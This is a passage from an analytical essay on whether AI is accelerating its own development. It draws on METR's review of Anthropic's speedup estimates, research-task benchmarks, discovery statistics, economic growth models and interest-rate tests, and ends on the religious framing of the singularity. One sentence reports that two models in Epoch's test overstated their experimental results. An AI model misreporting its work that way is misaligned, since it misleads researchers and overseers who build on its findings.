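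Outsiders could not have calculated METR's speedup figure of 1.9, because it depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a speedup of 1.7, and according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

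The index may also misstate AI's effects in the real world. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and might not extend to "messy" ones. In a March note, METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed a standard programming test. But METR also points to signs that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

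### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It reached this estimate partly by ruling out other causes, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, a store of new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI probably did play a large part in late 2025.

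Outsiders can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it leaves the 80% as the opinion of well-placed people, which can't be given the weight of a published measurement.

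Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it might have wanted its progress to look fast. But it also had a reason to make its progress look slow, because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", and Rodriguez notes that Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps on security and internal monitoring by the time it reaches that threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and a plausible link between that progress and AI doing the research.

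In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, the company was less sure. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold for an early warning. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic" threshold itself. Anthropic's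 public figure was therefore, if anything, on the low side, which makes it less likely that the company was inflating the speedup for investors.

Staff themselves report much larger gains. In informal polls, people using the most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the company by the same amount. In May, reviewing an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find it hard to judge such things accurately.

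An estimate from the spring casts some doubt on the 80%. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* put the speedup in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later. The speedup in research as a whole would have been smaller, since engineering is only part of it. METR's central figures imply that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast by October. Unless AI's contribution grew considerably over the summer, the 80% is too high. It may have grown that much, since the post came out before Anthropic announced Mythos, and The Indian Express notes METR's finding that AI's contribution has been growing.

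### From a doubled pace to a runaway loop

Researchers at Anthropic still run the development of its models. They told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant and can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But they also described "signs of life", which suggest that such contributions might come soon.

A feedback loop is possible without autonomy. If a better assistant helps people build an even better one sooner, AI is helping to improve AI, even if a person approves every step. METR had faulted Anthropic's earlier report for missing the possibility that development could accelerate substantially well before full automation.

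But a runaway loop needs the pace to keep rising, and so far there is good evidence of only one rise. Suppose the speed of progress was 1 last year and is 2 this year. Over the following years it might be 2.5, then 2.75, then 2.875, with each increase half the previous one. The speed would never reach 3, and progress would settle into ordinary exponential growth at a much higher rate than before. Or the speed might keep doubling, to 4, then 8, then 16. Both paths begin with the same doubling, so even a perfectly accurate measurement of it could not show which one progress will follow.

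The poll numbers, though weak, can illustrate how a large speedup might stall. Suppose AI made 55% of the research work twelve times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged. The whole would then go about twice as fast, which would reconcile what the staff say with what the index shows. If AI then became infinitely fast at the same 55%, the whole would still go only 2.2 times as fast as it did without AI. Almost all further acceleration would have to come from AI taking over some of the remaining 45%. The important question about Anthropic would then be how quickly that share is shrinking, the kind of detail that the public version leaves out.

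New training techniques can also speed up progress without any feedback loop. Epoch AI studied four measures of capability and found that progress had accelerated on three, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models cheaply by rewarding correct ones. This method, reinforcement learning, started as a small part of the companies' spending, so for a while they could increase spending on it much faster than their total budgets. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of what companies spend on computing.

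That slowdown had not arrived by late November. On 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold rise per year, the same rate that *METR Time Horizons* had calculated at the start of the year. On this measure, AI progress was very fast throughout 2026 but showed no clear further acceleration. A recent acceleration may not show up yet, because a trend fitted to many months of data changes little when only the last few are unusual.

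Some people have extrapolated from the recent acceleration anyway. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, used Anthropic's internal data to project that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with something close to full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that if acceleration compounds, an extrapolation she herself calls naive implies superintelligence within a year. The dispute is over whether acceleration will compound.

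METR does not think it can settle that dispute, but its staff see a significant risk that the pace will rise again. They saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. They are not confident in this view of the bottlenecks, which changed several times as they learned more. Their assessment is a good reason to prepare for a runaway loop, but a much weaker reason to expect one.

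### What AI can do in research without help

The length of the tasks that AI can complete alone is more encouraging than the index for believers in a loop, because it relates directly to the work that people still do. In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. In its November report, METR gave public models horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, and were also improving at tasks that are hard to score.

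OpenAI published figures on real research in the same week. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without further help, 46% of the two- to four-hour tasks its researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers.

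If agents complete a little under half of the tasks that take a person about three hours, their time horizon on OpenAI's own work is about three hours, a ninth of METR's figure of 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the models and the definition of success differ, and because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. They may keep the tasks that agents would fail, which raises the success rate, or hand over harder ones as the agents improve, which hides some of the progress. Still, one would expect a gap of about this kind if tidy tests overstate what agents can do.

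None of these tasks requires an AI to have an idea. Two other studies come closer to testing that. In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both also overstated their results. This could harm a research loop more than the poor results themselves, because the next round would build on partly false findings.

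Two newer models did better, but their training had already exposed them to the human method. This is a weakness in any test of this sort, because once a method is public, it enters the training data of later models and the test begins to measure memory. Even so, neither model fully solved the problem, which is a little surprising.

In July, Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested AI agents by leaving them to work on two research questions on which nothing had yet been published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally posed the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, and researchers may be hard to please about their own questions. Still, as in Epoch's findings, the agents could carry out the steps of a research project but did not produce worthwhile results.

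These studies used models that were behind the best by the autumn. At the rate METR reports, time horizons could more than double in the four months from July to November. Nobody has published an equally clean test of invention for the models that companies were using internally in November, so it is uncertain whether AI still lacks what the studies found missing in the summer.

### Discoveries that the public can count

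If AI were speeding up research in general, the world should be making more discoveries. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush collected records of discoveries in three areas, going back years where they could, and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. The results differed sharply between the areas.

The clearest acceleration was in finding security flaws in software. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. Of those 36, 15 showed some sign of AI involvement. For OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August. But 12 of the 15 cURL flaws with signs of AI involvement were of low severity, and the number of flaws known to have been used by attackers grew far more slowly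 than the number discovered.

The authors found that progress in mathematics had probably sped up, but they could not measure by how much with any precision. The number of new combinatorics papers posted online roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 a month to 743, but not every paper contains a discovery. They also checked several old lists of open problems, because nobody could have chosen these lists to suit AI. In 2026, AI had helped solve two of the listed problems and half of a third. They considered this weak evidence because solutions to such problems are rare in any year.

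The third area, making algorithms more efficient, matters most for self-improvement, and they saw no clear acceleration there in any of seven records. One of these was NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on fixed hardware. The training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, but the five contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small share of that reduction. In a similar contest for recognising images, an AI system set the latest accepted record by cutting the time about 23%, which was not unusual for that contest. The chess program Stockfish has been gaining about 50 Elo points a year from better software, but the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster.

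Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling, since other researchers had reported in January that a simple AI method improved on the best known results for every optimisation problem they tried. One possible explanation is that companies spent heavily looking for security flaws, partly out of fear, while nobody has a comparable reason to spend money on a hobbyists' contest. Another is that a company that finds a faster way to train its models has good reason to keep it secret. Anthropic had also limited how much Fable 5 would help outsiders develop advanced language models, so people entering such contests may have been working with a deliberately weakened assistant.

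The public record in August therefore neither supported nor ruled out a fast feedback loop inside the laboratories. METR's staff saw some of the private record that autumn, but Anthropic removed some material, including their estimates of algorithmic progress.

### Computing power, experiments and judgement

Naam argues against an imminent explosion on the grounds that AI completes little real research reliably. A system that is reliable only on tasks of about 15 minutes or less can't run a laboratory. One reply is that it doesn't need to, because assistants can double a company's pace without finishing long projects alone. Another is that the length of tasks AI can complete may grow quickly. If Naam's figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR finds on its own tasks, it would reach a 40-hour work week in about 26 months. Naam's figures would then be strong evidence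 against an explosion in 2027 but only weak evidence against one by 2030. That growth rate could easily prove too high, since AI may not improve as fast on real work as it does on tests.

A deeper disagreement is about whether more AI labour helps when something else is scarce. For example, according to the announcement that METR quotes, Google's AlphaEvolve system made one important piece of the code for training Gemini 23% faster. This reduced the total training time by only 1%, because that piece was a small fraction of the whole.

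Ho and Whitfill had warned that if computing power limits research, extra labour adds much less to the feedback than it seems to. METR saw no evidence that a lack of computing power for experiments would hold Anthropic back over the next year. This counts somewhat against the warning because it concerns a real company rather than a model of one, but METR is not confident in it. Anthropic has also kept adding computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but steady growth would still have supported it. No company has tried working with a fixed stock of chips, which the mathematical case for a runaway loop in software usually assumes.

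AI labour also uses chips. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The chips that run those assistants can't run experiments at the same time. As AI does more of the research, a company has to divide its computing power between AI labour and experiments, and the loop will slow if either gets too little.

Time is a separate limit, because in Ord's analysis a singularity in capability requires the rounds of improvement to become vanishingly short. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training within about four months, but the gaps between them probably don't show how long a round takes. A model that finished in September can have done little for another that finished in October, whose training may well have been under way already. The relevant measure is how long it takes for one model's work to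 be incorporated into its successor, and nobody has published that figure.

The dispute about judgement grew out of Anthropic's report that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that the figure is still informative. Kwa (2026) concludes that if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, but some of his colleagues disagree.

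How much extra code raises output depends on whether it can make up for a shortage of other inputs. Suppose that coding and everything else each took half of a researcher's time, and that the two can partly replace each other, as when someone tries ten versions of an idea because trying them is easier than thinking. In a common form of the model, eight times as much code then raises output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. If code and other work can't replace each other at all, even infinitely fast coding could at most double output. A commenter on Kwa's post pointed out that in this case useful code could not more than double either. An eightfold rise means that code is partly replacing other work, or that much of it has little value.

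Another reply came from a commenter whose team could test product ideas much faster than before, but found good ones about as often. If AI research is like this, AI will help researchers reject bad ideas faster, but the supply of good ones will limit how fast research advances. Epoch's test and the two rejected projects suggest that this was still true in the summer. That would change if AI's own ideas became good.

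### What the mathematical proofs add

AI's ideas have become good in mathematics. In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. METR had still counted it as open in an August note. Earlier in the year, Claude Fable and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim in algebra, and an AI model had disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. These results have made out of date a question Dwarkesh Patel asked as recently as April 2025, which was why models that had memorised nearly everything had not made a single discovery.

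These results rule out one reason self-improvement might fail, that machines can only rearrange what people already know. A system that proves what generations of mathematicians could not is original in every sense that matters for research. The proofs also count against the view that AI needs close guidance from an expert. In August, METR had already quoted Anthropic's account of an earlier result connected with the Riemann hypothesis. According to that account, an employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model.

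Whether the ability carries over to AI research is much less certain. A mathematician can work on a problem without running an experiment, and a finished proof is either right or wrong. A new training method may look good in a small test but turn out to be useless in a large one, and large tests are expensive. Companies can train models on huge numbers of proofs because computers can check them, but they can't do the same with training methods when each trial takes weeks.

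Someone else had also chosen the problems. Mathematicians have agreed for well over a century that the Riemann hypothesis is worth proving, but AI researchers have to work out for themselves which ideas will matter for the next model. A proof also does not improve the system that found it, whereas self-improvement requires discoveries about AI that speed up the next round of discoveries.

Claude Fable helped find the Jacobian counterexample, yet version 5 achieved only 2% of the human gain in Epoch's test. In at least one model, then, great mathematical ability did not come with a strong ability to improve AI. The two may be more closely linked in the more capable systems behind the later proofs, but Epoch's newer results can't settle this because the models tested already had the answer. Repeating the test with the latest internal models and an unpublished method would provide better evidence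 about the loop than another proof of a famous theorem.

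## Whether capable AI transforms the economy and society abruptly

In 2026 AI solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations, but most people lived much as before. In *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith says he thinks humankind has now built machines smarter than itself, yet people still commute, work at a computer and collect a pay cheque. Long-distance trucking, which most people expected AI to disrupt before mathematics, employs slightly more Americans than it did ten years ago.

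AI may be less capable than Smith thinks, or capable AI may change society only after people have done a great deal of other work. In the second case, premise 5, that superintelligence will quickly transform society, could be false even if the first four premises are true.

### The normal technology view

The best-known case for a slow transformation comes from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can and should stay in control of it. They divide progress into stages:

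- Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation turns those methods into products and applications.
- Adoption is the decision to use a product.
- Diffusion, as *Lab vs. Life* summarises it, is the change in working processes, organisations, laws and norms that supports adoption.

In an example from the legal review journal Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and the tool's widespread adoption by law firms is diffusion. Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor write that diffusion is limited by "the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

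Their main historical example is the electric factory. Before electricity, one large steam engine drove every machine in a factory through belts and gears. Owners first tried replacing the steam engine with an electric generator, and gained little. Electricity's real advantage was that it could power a machine wherever it was needed, so the whole factory could be laid out around the assembly line. Narayanan says in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that it took 40 years to work this out and to change how firms hired and trained people to suit it. He expects the equivalent stage for AI to take decades too, and thinks it has not really begun even in software engineering.

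In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he and Kapoor reduce the view to one idea, that a long causal chain connects AI capability to its effects on society. They call this a very weak claim, almost a tautology. They are right, but it doesn't imply that the effects will take decades, because a chain with many steps can still be fast if each step is fast. The prediction of decades comes from the historical record, so it is only as good as the comparison with electricity.

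Yascha Mounk made a different objection in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026). He said that something on the scale of electricity still feels fairly abnormal even if it takes decades. His objection is partly to the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor differ from people who expect a rupture in how fast they predict change will come.

#### How fast AI is spreading

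Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it for much. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

Those figures are from 2025, and use has grown a lot since, but there was still plenty of evidence of slow adoption in 2026. Early in the year, according to The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, 80% of firms in a large survey reported no effect on their productivity or employment. Altman called the spread of AI "sort of surprisingly slow" about five months before he declared that we were in the singularity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that adoption is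 growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In remarks collected in Mowshowitz's *AI #193*, an OpenAI employee says he still occasionally meets companies among America's hundred largest that have no coding agents. In the same collection, the head of a freight company recalls a large European firm that blamed German works councils for its lack of AI use.

Low adoption supports the normal technology view up to a point. It also means that a large part of the potential economic effect of today's models hasn't happened yet, so the economy could change considerably even if AI stopped improving.

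#### What changed in 2026

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said their framework would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system and better technical design cannot remove them. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if this happened. By July 2026, Narayanan had made this qualification part of his main thesis. He told a machine learning conference in Seoul that the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example.

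This significantly narrows his position, because the people who expect a rupture mostly expect self-improvement to cause it. He kept the rest of his position, and in the same talk he denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In a later online note, Narayanan predicts that even fully automating the tasks in most office jobs won't cause a discontinuity. He thinks AI will take over anything people understand well enough to specify, and people will do the work in between, which is hard to define but still essential.

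He uses software as a precedent. AI now writes roughly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers. These companies release new versions somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether their users are better off.

### AI that does the adapting

The most serious reply to the normal technology view is that earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to do the adapting. When factories adopted electric motors, somebody had to notice that the old layout was wrong, think of a better one, persuade the owner and retrain the staff. An AI as good as the best human managers and engineers could do much of that itself.

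Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. If he is right, AI will also be at least as good as the best experts at reorganising companies. In a December 2025 essay, he argued that companies would adopt such systems faster than they hire people. A new AI worker could read all of a company's files in minutes, and an employer who found a good one could copy it, whereas hiring a person is always somewhat risky. He therefore took slow adoption as a sign that AI still lacked important abilities.

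Abrupt change would not require old firms to adapt, either. If a new company staffed by AI sold the same accounting service at a tenth of the price, customers could switch to it. On this argument, the software precedent is weak, because the AI in that case still works as an assistant.

Some delays would remain, however clever the workers were. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the problems this causes. A new airline run entirely by AI would have to use the same system. Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made fast, while the bottlenecks are often regulations. In law, more productive lawyers on both sides may just produce longer arguments.

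So the reply is strong against delays that come from learning and reorganisation, but much weaker against delays that people choose. A works council can refuse an AI manager however capable it is. Governments could remove such barriers, and competition between countries might push them to, but the proponents have no special record of predicting politics.

### The economic case for explosive growth

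Economists have a more precise version of the argument for abrupt change. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as growth in world output of at least 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At that rate, the world economy would double in just over two and a half years. He concluded that advanced AI could plausibly cause explosive growth this century.

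The argument starts from a standard equation for output:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour and A is technology. The exponent α is usually about one-third. If a country doubles its capital and keeps the same workforce, output rises by only 26%, because there are no extra workers to run the new machines. Investment alone therefore can't keep an economy growing quickly, since workers can't be manufactured as machines can.

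If AI systems and robots could do everything that workers do, firms could build labour as they build machines. Doubling both K and L doubles output even if technology does not improve. Suppose a machine that replaces one worker costs $100,000, including its share of power and buildings, and earns $40,000 a year after running costs. If its owners spend all of that on more machines, the workforce grows by 40% a year. Some of the new workers could also do research, which raises A, so each doubling would take less time than the last. This would restore the loop between population and ideas that von Foerster's curve described, except that the population would grow by building machines rather than by having children.

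In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who helped found Mechanize two years later, thought explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence was not justified. Their main doubts were about regulation, physical bottlenecks in production and the speed of automation.

The word "broadly" matters because the machine in the example can replace any worker, including one who lays bricks or lifts patients. If a system could do only office work, the economy would still need people for other jobs and would again run short of them.

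#### When half the work stays slow

The bottleneck argument that Thorstad borrowed from Philippe Aghion and his colleagues also applies to whole economies. If half of all work, measured by time, becomes instantaneous and the other half doesn't change, a job that took 100 hours takes 50, and output only doubles. The example assumes that every job needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. If customers or firms can switch to things that AI makes quickly, output more than doubles.

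How abrupt a doubling feels depends on how long it takes. Over twenty years, it adds about 3.5% a year to growth, which would be excellent but recognisable. Over two years, it means growth of about 41% a year, which passes Davidson's threshold but ends once the doubling is complete. A single burst like that could be very disruptive without being the start of an explosion.

Growth can stay explosive only if the share of work that AI can't do keeps shrinking. If automation were the only source of growth, sustaining 30% a year would require that share to fall by 23% every year, from half of all work now to under 4% after ten years. The last few per cent would be the work that is hardest to automate or that people insist on keeping for themselves.

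That is a good reason for Erdil and Besiroglu's caution.

### Nordhaus's indicators of an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus looked in ordinary economic statistics for signs of an approaching explosion in growth. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, argues that the outcome depends on whether computing, which keeps getting cheaper, can easily replace other inputs. If it can, firms will use so much more of it that their total spending on it rises, and computing gradually becomes most of the economy. If it can't, its share of spending falls along with its price, and the slow parts of the economy limit overall growth.

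In an economy heading for a singularity, productivity growth should therefore speed up. Capital should take a rising share of national income as machines replace workers, and information technology should make up a rising share of that capital. Nordhaus found that most of his indicators went against these predictions. The two shares were rising, but so slowly that on current trends a singularity was about a century away.

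Information technology's share of investment is now rising much faster than it was when Nordhaus wrote. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about 2.5% of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. All other private investment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Productivity, which better reflects how a singularity would affect people's lives, shows no comparable change.

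These tests are limited because they rely on past data. Nordhaus extrapolated slow trends, but a hyperbola also looks like a slow trend for most of its length. A rising investment share could wrongly suggest that an economic singularity has begun, because investors can spend heavily on a technology that disappoints them. His indicators are better evidence that a singularity hasn't begun than of how far away it is.

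### What interest rates imply about expectations

Financial markets look forward, which is the attraction of a test that Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill them have little reason to save either. With fewer savers and more borrowers, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, should rise in both cases. A standard formula puts this as

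r = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of catastrophe, g is expected growth and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, impatience adds 1% and nobody fears a catastrophe, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

When the three published the argument, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 1.5%. They concluded that markets did not expect AI to transform the world within thirty years, for good or ill. Anyone who disagreed could in principle profit by betting that interest rates would rise.

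The test is good at ruling out confident expectations and poor at ruling out modest ones. Suppose traders see some chance that growth will be 30% a year from now on, and otherwise expect 2%. After ten years of 30% growth people would be about fourteen times as rich, so a bond's payout would hardly matter to them. They therefore price the bond almost entirely for the world in which growth stays normal. With γ at 1, the effects are:

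| Chance of 30% growth | Rise in ten-year rate | Rise in thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 point | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 6.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 100% | 28 points | 28 points |

A 10% chance of the most dramatic economic boom in history would change the thirty-year interest rate by less than half a percentage point, and bond markets move that much for many other reasons.

By 2025 the thirty-year real rate had risen to around 2.5%, but this may not mean that traders had come to expect transformative AI. A larger rise had already taken place during 2022, when central banks were fighting inflation. Heavy government borrowing can also raise rates, and Furman points out that the extra demand from the AI building boom does too, whatever anyone believes about superintelligence.

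In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate AI's influence on American bond yields by examining how they moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields tended to fall and then stay lower for weeks. On the standard economic model, this means that traders either expected less growth or thought outcomes such as extinction and extreme abundance had become less likely. A growing belief in the singularity should have raised yields instead.

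But the standard model assumes that everyone shares in the growth. A worker who expects AI to take their job may save more, which would push interest rates down even as total output soared. Bond traders also may not have thought hard about superintelligence, and one who bet on it thirty years early would go broke before the bet paid off. The bond market is therefore useful evidence about what investors believe, but weaker evidence about what AI will do.

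### The American economy in late 2026

Stock investors have been much more excited about AI than bond investors. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.63% of American GDP a year, a larger share than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took.

The data centre buildout has had a surprisingly small effect on the American economy so far. The economist Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of that economy to compare what actually happened with a scenario in which data centre spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of this went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. The buildout by itself had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about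 0.1 percentage points.

Rising share prices add to this by making people feel richer, so they spend more. Together, the two booms had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman estimates that if both ended, growth would be about half a point lower the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after, which is far from a recession. He adds that this is one model and the actual effects may differ.

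All of these are effects of spending on AI. The singularity claim is about the effects of using it, which should appear in productivity. Furman believes AI is starting to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of his estimate. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in American productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. They find small and mixed effects on employment, with some sign of an effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. They finished most of their analysis in June, before the autumn's more capable models.

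These figures are evidence against the claim that a rupture in the economy is already under way. If AI had begun in January to transform production on the scale of an industrial revolution, the change should be easy to see in the national accounts.

Small effects now are much weaker evidence about the years ahead, because people who expect a later rupture would expect them too. Suppose AI added 0.2% to output in 2026 and the gain doubled every year. It would be only 1.6% in 2029, which would be hard to distinguish from data revisions and the effects of oil prices, but nearly 26% by 2033. If the gain instead levelled off at 2%, the first few years would look the same. Furman's simulation can't distinguish these cases either, because it leaves out productivity and assumes that people form expectations from past patterns in the data, not from what they see AI doing.

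History could also change course without any unusual growth in GDP if AI gave one government overwhelming military power or let a small group control everyone else.

### Smith's case for changing the subject

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (20 November 2026), Smith accepts that an explosion would be enormously important but doubts that debating it helps anyone decide what to do.

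He thinks an explosion will happen if it is possible. Governments might slow AI down if they were frightened enough, but he doesn't believe they could stop it completely. He argues that halving the pace would move an explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and that safety research would be left behind as soon as the explosion began. But he dismisses the delay too quickly. In the earlier calculation, a safety measure that took a year to prepare could easily arrive too late, so two extra years might decide whether it was ready. Li and colleagues also showed that moving enough of the AI workforce out of capability research could turn explosive growth into exponential growth, so an explosion could be possible without being inevitable.

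His other main argument is stronger. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. If the present steady pace continues, he expects AI to be superhuman in most areas within a fairly small number of years. He had already written, in his introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. Refuting the intelligence explosion therefore would not show that the future will be calm.

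Smith also doubts that smooth progress in AI would produce smooth economic growth. Technologies usually reach a point where adopting them becomes worthwhile for a particular industry, and productivity in that industry then rises in a short, very fast burst. He cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines, and calls the bursts "little local Singularities".

Such bursts transform the economy abruptly only if they come close together. Suppose every industry doubles its productivity in two years once AI is good enough for it. If these doublings are spread over fifty years, productivity grows by an average of about 1.4% a year, which looks like ordinary progress in the statistics. If every industry starts within the same five years, the economy doubles in seven, growing by about 10% a year. Electricity reached different industries at different times partly because each needed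 its own machines. An AI that could learn any office job might become good enough for many industries at once, while hospitals, building sites and courts followed at different speeds.

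## Messianic language and inevitability in promoting the claim

Smith's phrase "little local Singularities" is a modest use of the word. Other writers have used it to describe an end to death, a paradise on Earth and a universe that wakes up. Scholars of religion point out that most of these hopes long predate computers.

Geraci and Robinson (2019) explain in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that an apocalypse is strictly a text that reports a divine revelation, though most people now use the word for the end of the world. People with apocalyptic beliefs expect history as we know it to end soon and something entirely different to replace it. Millenarians, named after the thousand years of Christ's reign in the Book of Revelation, expect an age of perfection on Earth. People with messianic beliefs expect a saviour, who in talk about AI may be the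 machine or the people who build it. Some evangelical churches believe in the Rapture, the moment when Christ will take believers up to heaven.

"Apocalyptic" now suggests disaster, but the ancient apocalypses promised a happy ending for the faithful. An optimist about AI can therefore be apocalyptic in the scholars' sense. The comparison rests mainly on four features:

| Feature | Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief | Writing about the singularity |
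|---|---|---|
| An imminent break | God will soon defeat the forces of evil | Machines will soon far surpass human intelligence |
| A judgement or rescue | The dead will rise and good people will stop suffering | Machines will end disease and death and bring back the dead |
| A transformed body | The saved will receive glorified, angelic bodies | People will move their minds into machines |
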